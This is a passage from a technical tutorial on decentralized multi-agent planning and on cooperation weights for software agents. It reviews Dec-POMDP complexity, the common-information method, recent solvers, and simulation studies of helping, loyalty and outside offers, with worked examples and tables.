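### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NEXP-hardness describes the worst cases in a problem class, and a particular team's problem may be much easier. The results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find a very good policy every time, but it may still be possible to find one for a particular large team. The results also describe how the effort grows with size, so exact planning may still be feasible for a small team with a short horizon.

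The tiling problem is hard because each agent's best answer depends arbitrarily on a long private history. Real teams often have structure that prevents this.

**Free communication.** If the agents can share all their observations without delay or penalty, they hold the same belief and can plan as one agent. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) showed that planning is then as hard as solving a POMDP, or an MDP if the shared observations reveal the state. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) warn that such planners are vulnerable to communication failures and still scale poorly, because the number of joint actions and observations multiplies with each added agent.

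Communication does not give the same benefit when sending messages reduces the team's reward. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011), adding such communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem considered. One reason is that the reduction may be so large that nobody would send a message, which leaves the original problem.

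**Partially nested information.** Ho and Chu (1972) studied teams in which any agent whose observations depend on another's action also knows everything the other knew when it acted. The agent can then work out the other's action and subtract its effect, so the other gains nothing by signalling. If the losses are quadratic, the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed, linear rules (with a constant if needed) are again optimal. Witsenhausen's problem lacks this property because agent 2 does not see x0. If it did, agent 1 could leave the position alone, agent 2 could report x0, and the loss would be zero.

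**Independent transitions.** Becker and co-authors studied agents that each have a local state, which they observe fully and which only their own actions affect. Only a shared reward connects them. For example, two robots might clean different floors and earn a team bonus if both finish by noon. Each robot then gains nothing by remembering more than its current state, so its policy needs only one action for each local state at each step. With 10 local states, a fixed start and a horizon of 4, the policy has at most 31 entries, instead of one for each of 1,111 histories. This reduces the problem's complexity from NEXP to NP, which is still hard for large teams. Goldman and Zilberstein also describe two algorithms that solve certain goal-directed problems in polynomial time.

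### The common-information method

Many teams share some of what they know, perhaps after a delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give a general method for turning the problem of such a team into a problem for one decision-maker:

1. Separate the common information from each agent's private information.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, which is a table that assigns an action to each possible value of that agent's private information.
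3. Treat the coordinator's task as a single-agent POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and everyone's private information. Its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents newly share.
4. Find the best prescriptions for each belief the coordinator may have, working backwards from the last step.
5. Let each agent run the coordinator's calculation itself. Because the calculation uses only common information, all agents get the same result. Each then applies its own prescription to its private information.

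The team therefore needs no actual coordinator or extra messages. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the original one, so the best solution to either gives the best solution to the other.

Their smallest example has two agents, and every variable in it has two values. Suppose two couriers both hear whether traffic is heavy or light. Each also knows whether its own van is full, and chooses the main road or the side road. A courier has four possible combinations of information and hence 16 policies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. Once both know that traffic is heavy, each courier needs only a prescription that assigns one road if its van is full and one if it isn't. Each courier has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. Light traffic adds another 16, so the designer compares 32 pairs instead of 256.

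The method works well only if the private information stays small. In the earlier example, each agent has 3 actions and 2 possible observations. If the agents share everything after one step, only each agent's latest observation is private, and the coordinator chooses among 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of prescriptions. If they share nothing, each has eight possible private histories by the fourth step, and the coordinator chooses among about 43 million pairs at that step alone. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies this exponential growth of private information as the bottleneck. Its method compresses each agent's history, and the paper proves a limit on how far the resulting error can distort the estimated values.

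### What recent algorithms can solve

Exact solvers avoid trying every policy. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA*, introduced the first heuristic search guaranteed to find the best joint policy. It builds policies piece by piece and makes an optimistic estimate of each unfinished policy's value, for instance by assuming that the agents will see the state from then on. If this estimate is below the value of a finished policy, the search can discard every way of completing the unfinished one.

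Koops and colleagues adapted this search to longer horizons by giving up the guarantee of finding the best plan. Their agents remember only the last few observations. With two possible observations and a memory of three, an agent distinguishes at most 8 cases at the last step of a 100-step problem, instead of 2^99 histories. A separate search computes an upper limit on what any policy could achieve by assuming that the agents learn the true state from time to time. The leading exact method could compute such limits only up to a horizon of 10 for a box-pushing problem and 6 for a small grid problem.

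| Test problem | Horizon | Best policy found | Upper limit | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 100 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 5.9% |
| Grid | 50 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 14.2% |
| DecTiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17.2% |

These figures come from Koops and colleagues' comparison of several solvers. Older methods found the best policies for the rovers and the grid. The box-pushing policy is almost certainly good enough for any practical purpose. For DecTiger, the gap could be due to a poor policy or a limit that is too high. All four are small test problems, so handling them over a long horizon does not mean that the methods can handle a large team.

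*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers teams whose actions have predictable effects. This predictability helps less than one might expect, since the number of joint histories still grows exponentially because the agents do not know the starting state. The paper's algorithm handles large problems by looking for an equilibrium, which can leave the team as stuck as the two agents at van B.

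Teams that can communicate only some of the time fall between the extremes. Al-Husseini and colleagues model teams whose chances of communicating depend on the state and on the agents' actions, such as aircraft and boats that evacuate patients while someone jams their signals. A plan can therefore include moving to a place where the agents can communicate. The model includes full sharing, no sharing and fixed delays as special cases, and they provide an exact search algorithm for it.

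The strongest recent guarantees apply when agents share information and their observations are informative. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) calls a problem γ-observable if different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different predictions of the joint observation, where γ measures how different they are. For example, a sensor that reports the true state with probability γ, and a random one otherwise, meets the condition. The paper gives planning and learning algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time when a problem has both observability and one of several standard forms of information sharing. With only one of the two, computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

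Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. The guarantee is therefore a theoretical advance, but it does not ensure a quick answer. In the learning result, the exponent also contains 1/γ⁴, which is 16 for a sensor with γ = 1/2 but 10,000 for one with γ = 1/10.

An equilibrium can also fall short of the best joint plan. Liu and Zhang show that choosing the best joint prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard with two agents, as map colouring is. They avoid this difficulty by adding conditions. For example, it is enough that the agents form a hierarchy in which each one knows all the private information of those below it, or that the states, observations, rewards and common information split into a separate part for each agent. The planner can then choose the prescriptions one agent at a time.

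Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, extend this work to agents that also learn what to tell each other, when sending messages is penalized. "Quasi-classical" is another name for partially nested. They show that the problem is intractable in general without this structure and give quasi-polynomial algorithms for several cases that have it. The added messages must preserve the structure, so a designer has reason to check how any new channel affects planning, as well as the penalty for using it.

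### Choosing a method

The designer can classify the problem by asking who knows what, when they know it, and whose actions affect it:

1. **Can the agents share every observation before each action, at negligible cost?** If so, plan for them as one agent, and prepare separate policies in case communication fails.
2. **Does each agent act only once, without affecting what the others observe?** If so, use the methods for one-step teams. Where Radner's conditions hold, improving one agent at a time is enough. With discrete actions, search through the policies if there are few of them, and otherwise approximate.
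3. **Does each agent know everything that was known to those whose actions affect its observations?** If so, look for linear rules if the problem is linear and quadratic with normal noise. For discrete problems, check the conditions of Liu and colleagues.
4. **Do the agents share their information after a short delay?** If so, use the common-information method, and count the prescriptions before starting.
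5. **Does each agent see and control its own separate part of the state?** If so, let its policy depend only on its current local state and the time.
6. **Does none of these apply?** Count the histories. Try an exact solver for a small problem with a horizon of up to about ten, and an approximate one with limited memory for longer horizons. If the problem is too large for search, or nobody can write down its probabilities, train the policies instead.

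The designer should also compute an upper limit by planning as if the agents shared all their information. If a policy comes close to this limit, more planning will gain little. A wide gap may mean that the policy is poor, and restarting the search from different policies can then help. The gap may also arise because the limit assumes information that the agents will never have, as in the delivery example. In that case, only better communication can close it.

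## Set the weight when the others' gains are uncertain

A team that can compute its best joint plan can follow it. Many teams can't, so their agents decide case by case. When a colleague asks for help and says what the help would be worth, the agent compares that estimate with the value of its other options. The cooperation weight determines how much the colleague's estimate counts in this comparison, even though the estimate may be wrong.

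### The argument for a lower weight

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for weights between 0 and 1. The first applies to agents with different owners. In a later version of their report, *Integrative Negotiation In Complex Organizational Agent Systems*, Zhang, Lesser and Wagner describe an agent that makes hard drives at IBM. It supplies a PC assembler in the same company, a regular partner at NEC and a distributor that buys occasionally. The owner may want the agent to weigh these three customers' gains differently because of whose welfare the owner thinks counts, even if there is no uncertainty about the gains.

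The second reason is that no agent inside a single organisation can know enough to cooperate fully, since it would have to know every agent's utility and the organisation's progress towards each of its goals. The first report concludes that partial cooperation may work better in this case, but calls this a "feeling", which the simulation is supposed to support.

Choosing between two jobs takes less knowledge than that, because the agent only has to know what difference its choice makes to the others. The same group used this fact earlier in *Cooperative, MultiStep Negotiation Over a Multi-Dimensional Utility Function* (Zhang, Podorozhny and Lesser, 2000), where agents negotiate by exchanging the marginal gain and marginal cost of a task. These two numbers summarise each agent's local situation, so agents need fewer messages. A helper that knows both can be fully cooperative without knowing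 anyone's whole utility function. But the numbers may be inaccurate, and in that case the argument has some force.

The IBM example also confuses full cooperation with always accommodating the assembler. IBM sometimes earns more when the drive maker sells to the distributor than when it supplies IBM's own assembler, and Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for not always accommodating the assembler. But a fully cooperative drive maker (k = 1) wouldn't always accommodate it either. If the distributor's order is worth 12 to the two IBM agents together and the assembler's is worth 10, that drive maker sells to the distributor.

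### How a request carries its value

In the simulation, each agent collects "motivational quantities", which are units of progress towards its goals, such as money. When the computer producer asks for hardware, it offers 3 units of money and also attaches a "relational" quantity equal to what it expects to gain from the job. The hardware producer multiplies this quantity by k and adds the result to the 3 units of money. Its scheduler then treats the total like the value of any other job.

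In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a customer pays 20 for a computer due at time 70, plus a bonus of 1% of the price for each unit of time it arrives early. The computer producer promises delivery at time 40, so the bonus is 6. After paying 3 each for hardware and shipping, the producer gains 20, and it attaches half of that, 10, to each request.

The hardware producer has time for two jobs between times 10 and 30. The hardware request and an outside order worth 9 both have to be finished by time 20, so it can accept only one. Another outside order, worth 4, can be done afterwards. The producer therefore compares 3 + 10k with 9 and helps if k exceeds 0.6. At k = 1 it earns 7 for itself, and at k = 0 or k = 1/2 it earns 13. If the competing order were worth 7, an agent with k = 1/2 would help too.

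The weight can differ between colleagues and between subjects. A person might help a colleague with shared work but refuse to give them a lift home. Instead of multiplying a colleague's gains by a weight, an agent can also apply a curve, for example one that counts the gains fully up to some amount and ignores any beyond it. Zhang et al. leave open how an agent should choose its weight, but they list things it should consider, such as the other agent's goals and the two agents' past dealings.

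### What the simulation found

The hardware producer and the transport agent each used k = 0, k = 1/2 or k = 1 towards the computer producer, which makes nine combinations. Zhang and colleagues ran all nine on the same 48 sets of randomly generated jobs. The table gives the resulting team welfare. Its last two columns average over the transport agent's three attitudes.

| Hardware producer | Transport agent at k = 0 | Transport agent at k = 1/2 | Transport agent at k = 1 | Average welfare | Hardware producer's own average |
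|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1649 | 1692 | 1686 | 1676 | 582 |
| k = 1/2 | 1702 | 1886 | 1905 | 1831 | 487 |
| k = 1 | 1672 | 1967 | 2022 | 1887 | 395 |

Welfare was highest when both helpers were fully cooperative, 23% higher than when both were self-interested. Tests at the 1% significance level support a gain of more than 330 for two fully cooperative helpers and more than 180 for two half-cooperative ones. When one helper was fully cooperative and the other self-interested, welfare rose by 23 or 37, depending on which one cooperated, and neither increase was significant at that level.

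From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent should not cooperate fully if it does not know the other helper's attitude. They write that half cooperation sacrifices less of the agent's own utility for more global utility. The averages do not support this as a claim about welfare, since full cooperation by the hardware producer raises average welfare by 211 over self-interest and half cooperation raises it by 155.

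Half cooperation adds more to team welfare for each unit the hardware producer gives up. The producer loses 96 under half cooperation and 188 under full cooperation, and each unit lost adds about 1.6 to welfare in the first case and 1.1 in the second. But team welfare already includes this loss, so a designer who subtracts it again, or divides by it, counts it twice. The ratio of welfare gained to loss matters to an owner who has to bear the loss alone, and such an owner has a goal other than team welfare.

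The first report's similar summary for the transport agent does not match the nine totals. It gives an average welfare of 1846 when the transport agent cooperates fully and 1751 when it cooperates by half, while the totals above give 1871 and 1848. Full cooperation still has the highest average, but its lead over half cooperation is 23 instead of 95. The later version leaves this summary out.

Half cooperation by the hardware producer gives the highest welfare only when the transport agent is self-interested, and then by a margin of 30. No published test shows whether a gap of this size is more than chance. If the gap is real and the transport agent is either self-interested or fully cooperative, the hardware producer should choose k = 1/2 over k = 1 only if the chance of a self-interested partner is above about 80%. If the partner is either self-interested or half-cooperative, the threshold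 is about 73%. Full cooperation had the highest average welfare because the three attitudes were equally common in the average, so self-interested partners made up only a third of it.

### What the figure of 7 leaves out

Without a bonus, the computer producer gains 14 on a finished computer and attaches 7 to each request. The division is fair in a bookkeeping sense, but it does not measure what the hardware producer's help achieves. If the transport agent is certain to ship, the hardware makes the difference between a gain of 14 and no gain at all. If the transport agent refuses, the computer producer has bought hardware for 3 that it cannot use. With a probability q of shipping, its expected gain is

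14q − 3(1 − q) = 17q − 3

This equals 7 when q is 10/17 (about 0.59). The attached figure is too high for an unreliable partner and too low for a reliable one.

The simulation shows the same dependence. When the transport agent was self-interested, the hardware producer gave up 211 by moving from k = 0 to k = 1, and the computer producer gained 251. When the transport agent was fully cooperative, the hardware producer gave up 172 by the same move, and the computer producer gained 541. The hardware producer received the same kind of figure in both cases, although its help was worth about twice as much to the computer producer in the second.

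The hardware producer's choices also show why half cooperation came out ahead with a self-interested partner. In a direct choice between the request and one outside order, the hardware producer accepts the request if the order is worth less than 3 + 7k, so it turns down orders worth up to 6.5 at k = 1/2 and up to 10 at k = 1. When k rose from 1/2 to 1, the hardware producer lost a further 103 and the computer producer gained only 79, because the hardware producer was giving up its best outside orders for computers that often failed to ship.

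In the later version, Zhang and colleagues add an experiment in which outside orders are worth 11 to 19 instead of 2 to 10. Full cooperation by both helpers lowered welfare to 93% of the self-interested level, and half cooperation lowered it to 98%. They conclude that both agents should be self-interested in this case.

In the second experiment, a team of fully informed, fully cooperative agents would also have taken the outside orders. Leaving bonuses aside, a computer brings in 20 from outside the team. The jobs take long enough that each of the two helpers usually has to drop one outside order to work on it. In the first experiment, the two dropped orders were worth at most 20 together, so the team should have built the computer. In the second, they were worth at least 22, so the team should have declined to build it. Agents at k = 1 with correct figures would have chosen well in both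 experiments, and their welfare in the second could not have fallen to 93%.

The loss probably comes from bonuses and poor coordination. A fully cooperative helper values a standard request at 10, less than any outside order in this range. When a bonus raises the figure attached to the request to 10, the helper values the request at 13 and drops an order worth 11 or 12 to help. Its partner may refuse because it has an offer of 17, and then the computer is never delivered. The first helper gave its colleague's gain the right weight but overestimated the chance that its help would be useful.

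### Weight and discount

To separate the two effects, consider a job worth 3 to the helper and, with probability p, worth 7 to a colleague. A fully cooperative agent helps if its outside offer is below

3 + 7p

An agent with weight k that takes the 7 at face value helps if the offer is below

3 + 7k

The two agents behave alike whenever k = p, as they did earlier when both were 1/2, but a fixed k can't match a probability that varies. Suppose the outside offer is 6. The colleague's job is worth 9.3 to the team on average when p = 0.9, so the agent should help, but only 3.7 when p = 0.1, so it should take the outside offer. An agent that treats the 7 as certain and uses a fixed k helps in both cases if k is above 3/7 and in neither if k is below that, so it gets one case wrong. If the two cases are equally common, the team averages 6.5 when the agent always helps, 6 when it never helps, and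 7.65 when it helps only at p = 0.9.

The next table extends this to outside offers equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10. Half of the colleague's requests have a probability of 0.9, and the other half have a probability of 0.1.

| How the helper decides | Average team welfare per request |
|---|---|
| k = 0 | 6.50 |
| k = 1, taking the 7 at face value | 6.50 |
| k = 1/2, taking the 7 at face value | 7.27 |
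| k = 1/2, multiplying the 7 by its probability | 7.44 |
| k = 1, multiplying the 7 by its probability | 7.76 |
| k = 1, knowing whether the colleague will gain | 8.03 |

A designer who tested only the first three rules would find that half cooperation beats both extremes. That result is correct for agents that cannot judge a claim but unreliable for others. Once the helper uses the probabilities, raising k from 1/2 to 1 again improves the team's welfare.

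If an agent cannot tell good requests from bad ones, the designer can calculate a lower weight for the agent to use. If outside offers are unrelated to the chance of success, the best fixed weight is the average fraction of the claimed gains that is realized, which is 1/2 in this example. The designer can estimate this fraction from records of past requests, but must re-estimate it when the partners change. If the transport agent becomes more reliable, p rises, and a weight of 1/2 then makes the hardware producer refuse jobs it should accept.

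### Noisy estimates

A claim can also be wrong by degrees. The colleague gains something, but more or less than it expected. Suppose that gains from jobs of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and that a colleague's claim c equals the true gain plus an independent error with variance σ². The best estimate of the true gain is

m + b(c − m), with b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each claim towards the mean. When the claims are noisier, b is smaller and the estimate stays closer to m.

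In the delivery example the mean was zero, so shrinking a reading toward the mean was the same as multiplying it by a number below 1. Gains from helping a colleague usually have a positive mean, which makes the two methods differ. If m = 5 and both variances are 4, then b = 1/2, so a claim of 9 becomes an estimate of 7 and a claim of 1 becomes an estimate of 3. An agent that halves every claim would use 4.5 and 0.5. Both estimates are too low, and the agent has lowered the small claim when it should have raised it.

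These errors change decisions. Suppose again that the job is worth 3 to the helper:

- With a claim of 9 and an outside offer of 9, the job is worth 10 to the team on the best estimate, so the agent should help. An agent that halves the claim values the job at 7.5 and refuses.
- With a claim of 9 and an outside offer of 11, the agent should refuse. An agent that believes the claim values the job at 12 and helps.
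- With a claim of 1 and an outside offer of 5, the agent should help, because the job is worth 6. It would refuse if it believed the claim, and also if it halved it.

The designer can find the right correction by fitting a straight line that predicts colleagues' actual gains from their past claims. The line has slope b and intercept (1 − b)m. Using a cooperation weight to account for doubt about the claims applies the same correction but forces the line through zero. This works when each claim comes true either completely or not at all, with the same probability whatever its size. It works badly when small claims tend to understate the actual gains.

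If the helper turns down every small claim, it never learns what those jobs would have been worth, which leaves a gap in the records. It can fill the gap by occasionally accepting a few when the outside offers are poor, because it then gives up little.

### Choosing among several requests

A helper with several requests will usually choose the one with the largest claimed gain. Even if each colleague's errors average zero, the chosen request's claim tends to be too high, because overestimating a request's gain makes it more likely to be chosen. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

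With the figures above and five colleagues, the highest claim averages 8.3, but the colleague who makes it gains only 6.6 on average. With twenty, the highest claim averages 10.3 and the gain 7.6. A helper that believes the claims will turn down outside offers it should take, and will do so more often as the organisation grows.

Multiplying the claims by a fixed number does not solve this, because the right multiplier depends on the number of colleagues. For the winning claim it is about 0.80 with five colleagues and 0.74 with twenty, and with a single colleague there is on average nothing to correct. Shrinkage makes this adjustment automatically. Applied to the average winning claim, it gives 6.6 with five colleagues and 7.6 with twenty, which are the true averages. Shrinkage does need roughly the right mean and variances. If the designer sets m too high, every estimate is too high.

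Shrinkage can also change which colleague the helper chooses. Suppose one colleague claims a gain of 8 with an error variance of 1, and another claims 9 with an error variance of 16. The shrunken estimates are 7.4 and 5.8, so the helper should choose the first colleague. If the helper gave both claims the same weight, their order would not change and it would choose the second.

For the same reason, a common weight doesn't deter exaggeration. If the helper halves everyone's claims, the colleague who exaggerates most still gets the help. A correction based on each colleague's own record puts the exaggerator at a disadvantage the next time, but somebody has to measure what the colleague really gained.

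### An agent's objective and its attitude in negotiation

In the table of helping rules, an agent that takes claims at face value serves the team best with k = 1/2. Such an agent can have a fully cooperative objective, wanting only the highest team welfare, and still apply a weight of one half in each negotiation.

The Massachusetts group then studied how an agent's local attitude relates to the utility of the whole system in *Degree of Local Cooperation and Its Implication on Global Utility* (Shen, Zhang and Lesser, 2004). In *OAR*, Shen, Weber and Lesser (2005) used a probabilistic model of negotiating agents to argue that how cooperative an agent is isn't directly related to how self-directed it is.

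Conversely, a self-interested agent may help others because doing so benefits it later. Zhang and colleagues discuss a scheme by Glass and Grosz in which an agent that abandons group tasks for better outside offers receives less valuable group tasks in future. This gives an agent that cares only about its own long-run income a reason to act as if k were above 0. An observer who inferred from this behaviour that the agent valued the others' gains would be wrong, and would find out if the future tasks stopped coming, because the agent would then lose this reason to help.

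Payments give the designer another way to change the helper's behaviour. Suppose the computer producer pays each helper r instead of 3. It then gains 20 − 2r on a finished computer and attaches half of that, 10 − r, to each request. The helper values the request at

r + k(10 − r)

At k = 1 the helper's limit is 10 whatever the payment, because a fully cooperative agent doesn't mind who gets the money. At k = 0 the limit equals the payment, r. Raising the payment from 3 to 6 lifts a self-interested helper's limit from 3 to 6 and a half-cooperative helper's from 6.5 to 8. The designer can therefore get more help from a self-interested agent without changing what it cares about. However, the payment does not make the claim more accurate. A self-interested agent that receives 6 for hardware will supply it even if nobody is going to ship the computer.

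### Settling the linked question first

Much of the uncertainty in this supply chain is about whether the transport agent will ship. If the computer producer finds that out before it asks for hardware, it can attach a much better figure to its request. In the table of helping rules, knowing the outcome raises average welfare per request from 7.27 to 8.03 for an agent that knew only the overall chance of one half, and from 7.76 to 8.03 for one that already knew each request's probability.

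Asking first takes time, and the harm from the delay can outweigh the benefit of the answer. In *Efficient Management of Multi-Linked Negotiation Based on a Formalized Model*, Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah study a similar supply chain, in which the computer producer negotiates with its customer, the hardware producer and the transport agent. If the customer wants a reply by time 8 and the computer producer waits for both suppliers, it may lose the order. If it answers the customer first, it may promise a date that the suppliers cannot meet.

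The order of the negotiations also matters. In one of their examples, an agent needs two other agents to do one task each, and the second task takes half as long if the first is finished before it starts. The agent settles the second task first, for times 20 to 40, and then learns that the first will be done at time 25. It could have scheduled the second task for times 25 to 35, but it could not judge that agreement properly before it knew when the first task would finish. Their method searches for a good order of negotiation and leaves slack in the schedule, so that an agent can negotiate some tasks in parallel without making conflicting promises.

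In the same model, either side pays a penalty if it withdraws from an agreement. With a reward of 10 and a penalty rate of 0.5, the penalty is 5. This lets a helper commit early and still leave if the other part of the job falls through. If the penalty only moves money between team members, it doesn't change team welfare, so a fully cooperative agent should ignore it when deciding whether to withdraw. The agent should compare what the two jobs would bring from then on, counting work already done only as far as the team can still recover it.

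## Test the weight against scarcity, outside offers and selfish partners

Zhang and colleagues' supply chain had three agents, and its main shortage was the helpers' time. Other researchers have tested larger teams under more kinds of pressure, and some interpret their results as support for moderate cooperation. To judge that interpretation, the designer has to convert each experiment's settings into k, but some of the settings are not cooperation weights.

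### Too few bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings tested their decision rule in Phoenix, a simulation of fires in a park. Six agents, called firebosses, each protect one region with their own bulldozers, and an agent's utility falls as it loses land. A fireboss with a fire can ask another for a bulldozer, but the fire keeps spreading while the fireboss waits for an answer, and the lender is weaker if a fire starts in its own region. The fireboss estimates these effects and the probability that the other agent will agree, and updates that probability as agents accept or reject requests.

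Hogg and Jennings tried five weightings. They gave each agent one, two or three bulldozers (three is the most a single fire requires) and set the agents' thinking speed to slow, medium or fast. Each run had two to six fires, and they averaged the results over 12 runs.

Suppose fire has broken out in A's region, and borrowing a bulldozer from C would save A 20 hectares. A loses 2 hectares while waiting for C's answer. If C lends the bulldozer, it expects to lose 8 hectares, because it has a 20% chance of a fire in which it would lose an extra 40 without the bulldozer. If A expects C to agree, it asks when its net gain exceeds k times C's expected loss (18 > 8k). C lends when k times A's gain exceeds its own expected loss (20k > 8). In the table, both agents use the same weighting.

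| Attitude | Own : others | k | Does A ask? | Would C lend? | Hectares the pair saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | 0 | yes | no | −2 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 1/3 | yes | no | −2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes | 10 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | 3 | no | yes | 0 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | none | no | yes | 0 |

In the simulation, the types of agent ranked in much the same order for the whole park. Balanced agents lost the least land, social-tendency agents generally did well, selfless agents did worse than both, and the two self-biased kinds came last. The self-biased agents wasted time making requests that other self-biased agents refused. With plenty of bulldozers the differences shrank, because agents could fight their fires without help. Changing the thinking speed gave similar results.

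In Hogg and Jennings' result, "balanced" means k = 1, so the result supports full cooperation over both lower and higher weights.

Hogg and Jennings also plotted the losses of a single sample agent, and by that measure the social-tendency agents did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. They explain this by saying that these agents ask for help because it is so valuable, while their neighbours decide they would lose too much by lending. But at k = 3 an agent should ask less readily than a balanced one and lend more readily. Also, when all six agents use the same weighting, the average loss per agent is exactly a sixth of the park's loss, so a weighting cannot be good for the park and bad for the average agent. The sample agent's region, or chance, may explain the difference.

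### Lending to selfish firebosses

Hogg and Jennings then mixed selfish agents into selfless and balanced societies, at shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. With six firebosses, only the 50% share can be exact. Selfless agents were exploited most because they hand over a bulldozer whenever they can, and their losses grew fastest as the selfish share rose. Balanced agents also lost more land, but their losses grew more slowly because they keep a bulldozer when it is worth more at home. The park as a whole also did worse in both mixtures, though the decline was more gradual with balanced agents.

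Adding a few selfish agents to a selfless society improved it at first. Selfless agents rarely ask for anything, so their spare bulldozers stood idle, and the selfish agents' requests moved some of those bulldozers to fires. Balanced agents make such requests themselves, so this result is no reason to add selfish agents to a balanced team.

A selfish partner can exploit an agent without harming the team. In the example, a balanced C that lends to a selfish A gives up 8 hectares to save A 20. C is worse off and may never get a favour in return, but the park gains 12 hectares overall. A selfless C would also lend if its own expected loss were 24, and then the park would lose 4.

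Selfish neighbours should still make a fully cooperative agent more careful. C cannot count on them to lend it a bulldozer in return, so lending them one exposes it to a larger loss. If that raises its expected loss from 8 to 22 hectares, C should refuse, and at k = 1 it will. C should account for selfish neighbours when it estimates its own loss. Lowering k for everyone would also make it refuse neighbours who return favours.

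### When there is no time to consider everyone

Hogg and Jennings think an agent can feasibly estimate every acquaintance's gains in a system of tens of agents, but that doing so is usually too slow with hundreds or thousands. They propose that an agent under pressure consider only some of its acquaintances. It could also give its own utility more weight, especially when it believes it can get resources from others.

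An agent saves computation by considering fewer neighbours, but not by giving each one a smaller weight, unless that weight is zero. It has to estimate a neighbour's loss whether it multiplies that loss by 1/4 or 1/2. It also has to choose the right agents to leave out. If A is deciding whether to borrow from C, and D's prospects are the same either way, A can ignore D without changing its decision. But if A ignores C, it acts selfishly towards the agent its request affects most.

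Hogg and Jennings suggest that agents learn whom to consider, for instance by no longer asking those who have refused before. They later built an agent that switches between decision strategies according to its resources (*Socially intelligent reasoning for autonomous agents*, 2001). They report that switching improved the agent's performance, and that the agent could also learn from past encounters when to switch.

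### Outside offers and excess loyalty

The agents in Phoenix decide whether to help. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, study agents that have already promised to do something for the team and then receive a better outside offer. Their simulator, SPIRE, models 12 agents that maintain a cluster of workstations. Each week the group has 400 tasks, each worth 5 to 100, and its members receive 250 to 350 outside offers, which are worth more on average than the tasks.

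An agent that accepts an outside offer abandons the task it had at that time. If a colleague is free and able to do the task, they take it over and earn its value. Otherwise the task goes undone. The group loses value in either case, more when nobody can step in, and all members share the loss equally. Agents that abandon tasks also fall in a ranking and receive less valuable tasks in later weeks. Glass and Grosz ran each setting 30 times for 52 simulated weeks and excluded the first ten weeks from the statistics.

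To make agents more loyal, they added an internal reward, which they call brownie points. If the task is worth b and the offer g, an agent that stays gains g/b points and one that leaves loses b²/g. The agent chooses the option with the higher value of

(1 − w) × income + w × brownie points

Income here includes a forecast for later weeks. The agent divides each of the two quantities by its larger value across the two options before adding them, so the units do not matter.

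Suppose the task is worth 40, the offer is worth 80, and the agent has 200 points. It would have 202 points if it stayed and 180 if it left. If staying also reduces its expected income by 3%, the agent stays only when w is above about 0.22.

The right choice for the group depends on facts that the points don't reflect, because the agent loses the same 20 points whether or not a colleague is free. If one is free, leaving brings in 80 from outside and the colleague still earns the 40, so the agent should leave unless its departure causes the group losses of more than 80. If nobody is free, the group also forgoes the 40, so the agent should leave only if those losses are below 40.

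As w increased, agents abandoned fewer tasks and income from group tasks rose steadily. Total income, which includes outside earnings, peaked at w = 0.3, although a few neighbouring values were within the margin of error. At higher values, agents turned down outside offers that would have more than covered the group's costs. Glass and Grosz conclude that communities of less socially conscious, "more balanced" agents do better.

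The peak shows that agents can be too loyal to their assigned tasks, not that they can care too much about the group's welfare. The group's welfare in this simulation is total income, so a fully cooperative agent with good estimates would try to maximise that total and would leave whenever leaving raised it. The parameter w sets how much an agent values keeping its promises, whatever its colleagues gain from them, so it is not a cooperation weight. At w = 0 an agent counts only its own income and its own twelfth of the costs, which corresponds to k = 0, but no setting of w corresponds to k = 1.

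The peak also disappeared when each time slot had two tasks instead of ten. Total income was roughly the same for every w from 0.1 to 0.7, and it appeared to be highest at zero. With so few tasks, most colleagues are free to take over an abandoned one. Glass and Grosz still advise against w = 0, because agents abandon the most tasks at that setting. If a designer values completing those tasks for reasons the income figures leave out, the team's payoff should include that value.

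Agents that knew when the simulation would end behaved well for most of the year, but in the final week they abandoned nearly three times as many tasks as agents that didn't know the end date, because a worse ranking could no longer hurt them. Glass and Grosz recommend that designers keep agents from knowing exactly how long the group will last.

### Penalties and free riders

*The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) compares two ways of punishing agents who leave, using SPIRE with 60 agents. Under the ranking norm, agents with a poor record receive less valuable tasks, as before. Under the discounting norm, they receive less pay for some of their tasks.

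The average agent earned most at w = 0.1 under the ranking norm and at w = 0 under the discounting norm. Grosz and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that this is because agents can forecast their future income better under discounting. A pay cut depends mainly on an agent's own record, whereas its rank depends on what all the others do. If they are right, the brownie points partly made up for a poor estimate of the future loss, much as a lower k can make up for a colleague's inflated claims.

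Their tests of scarcity varied the number of outside offers, which determines how quickly the group runs out of replacements:

| Outside offers, as a share of group tasks | No replacement free, ranking norm | No replacement free, discounting norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% of offers | 0.16% |
| 30% | 5% | 2% |
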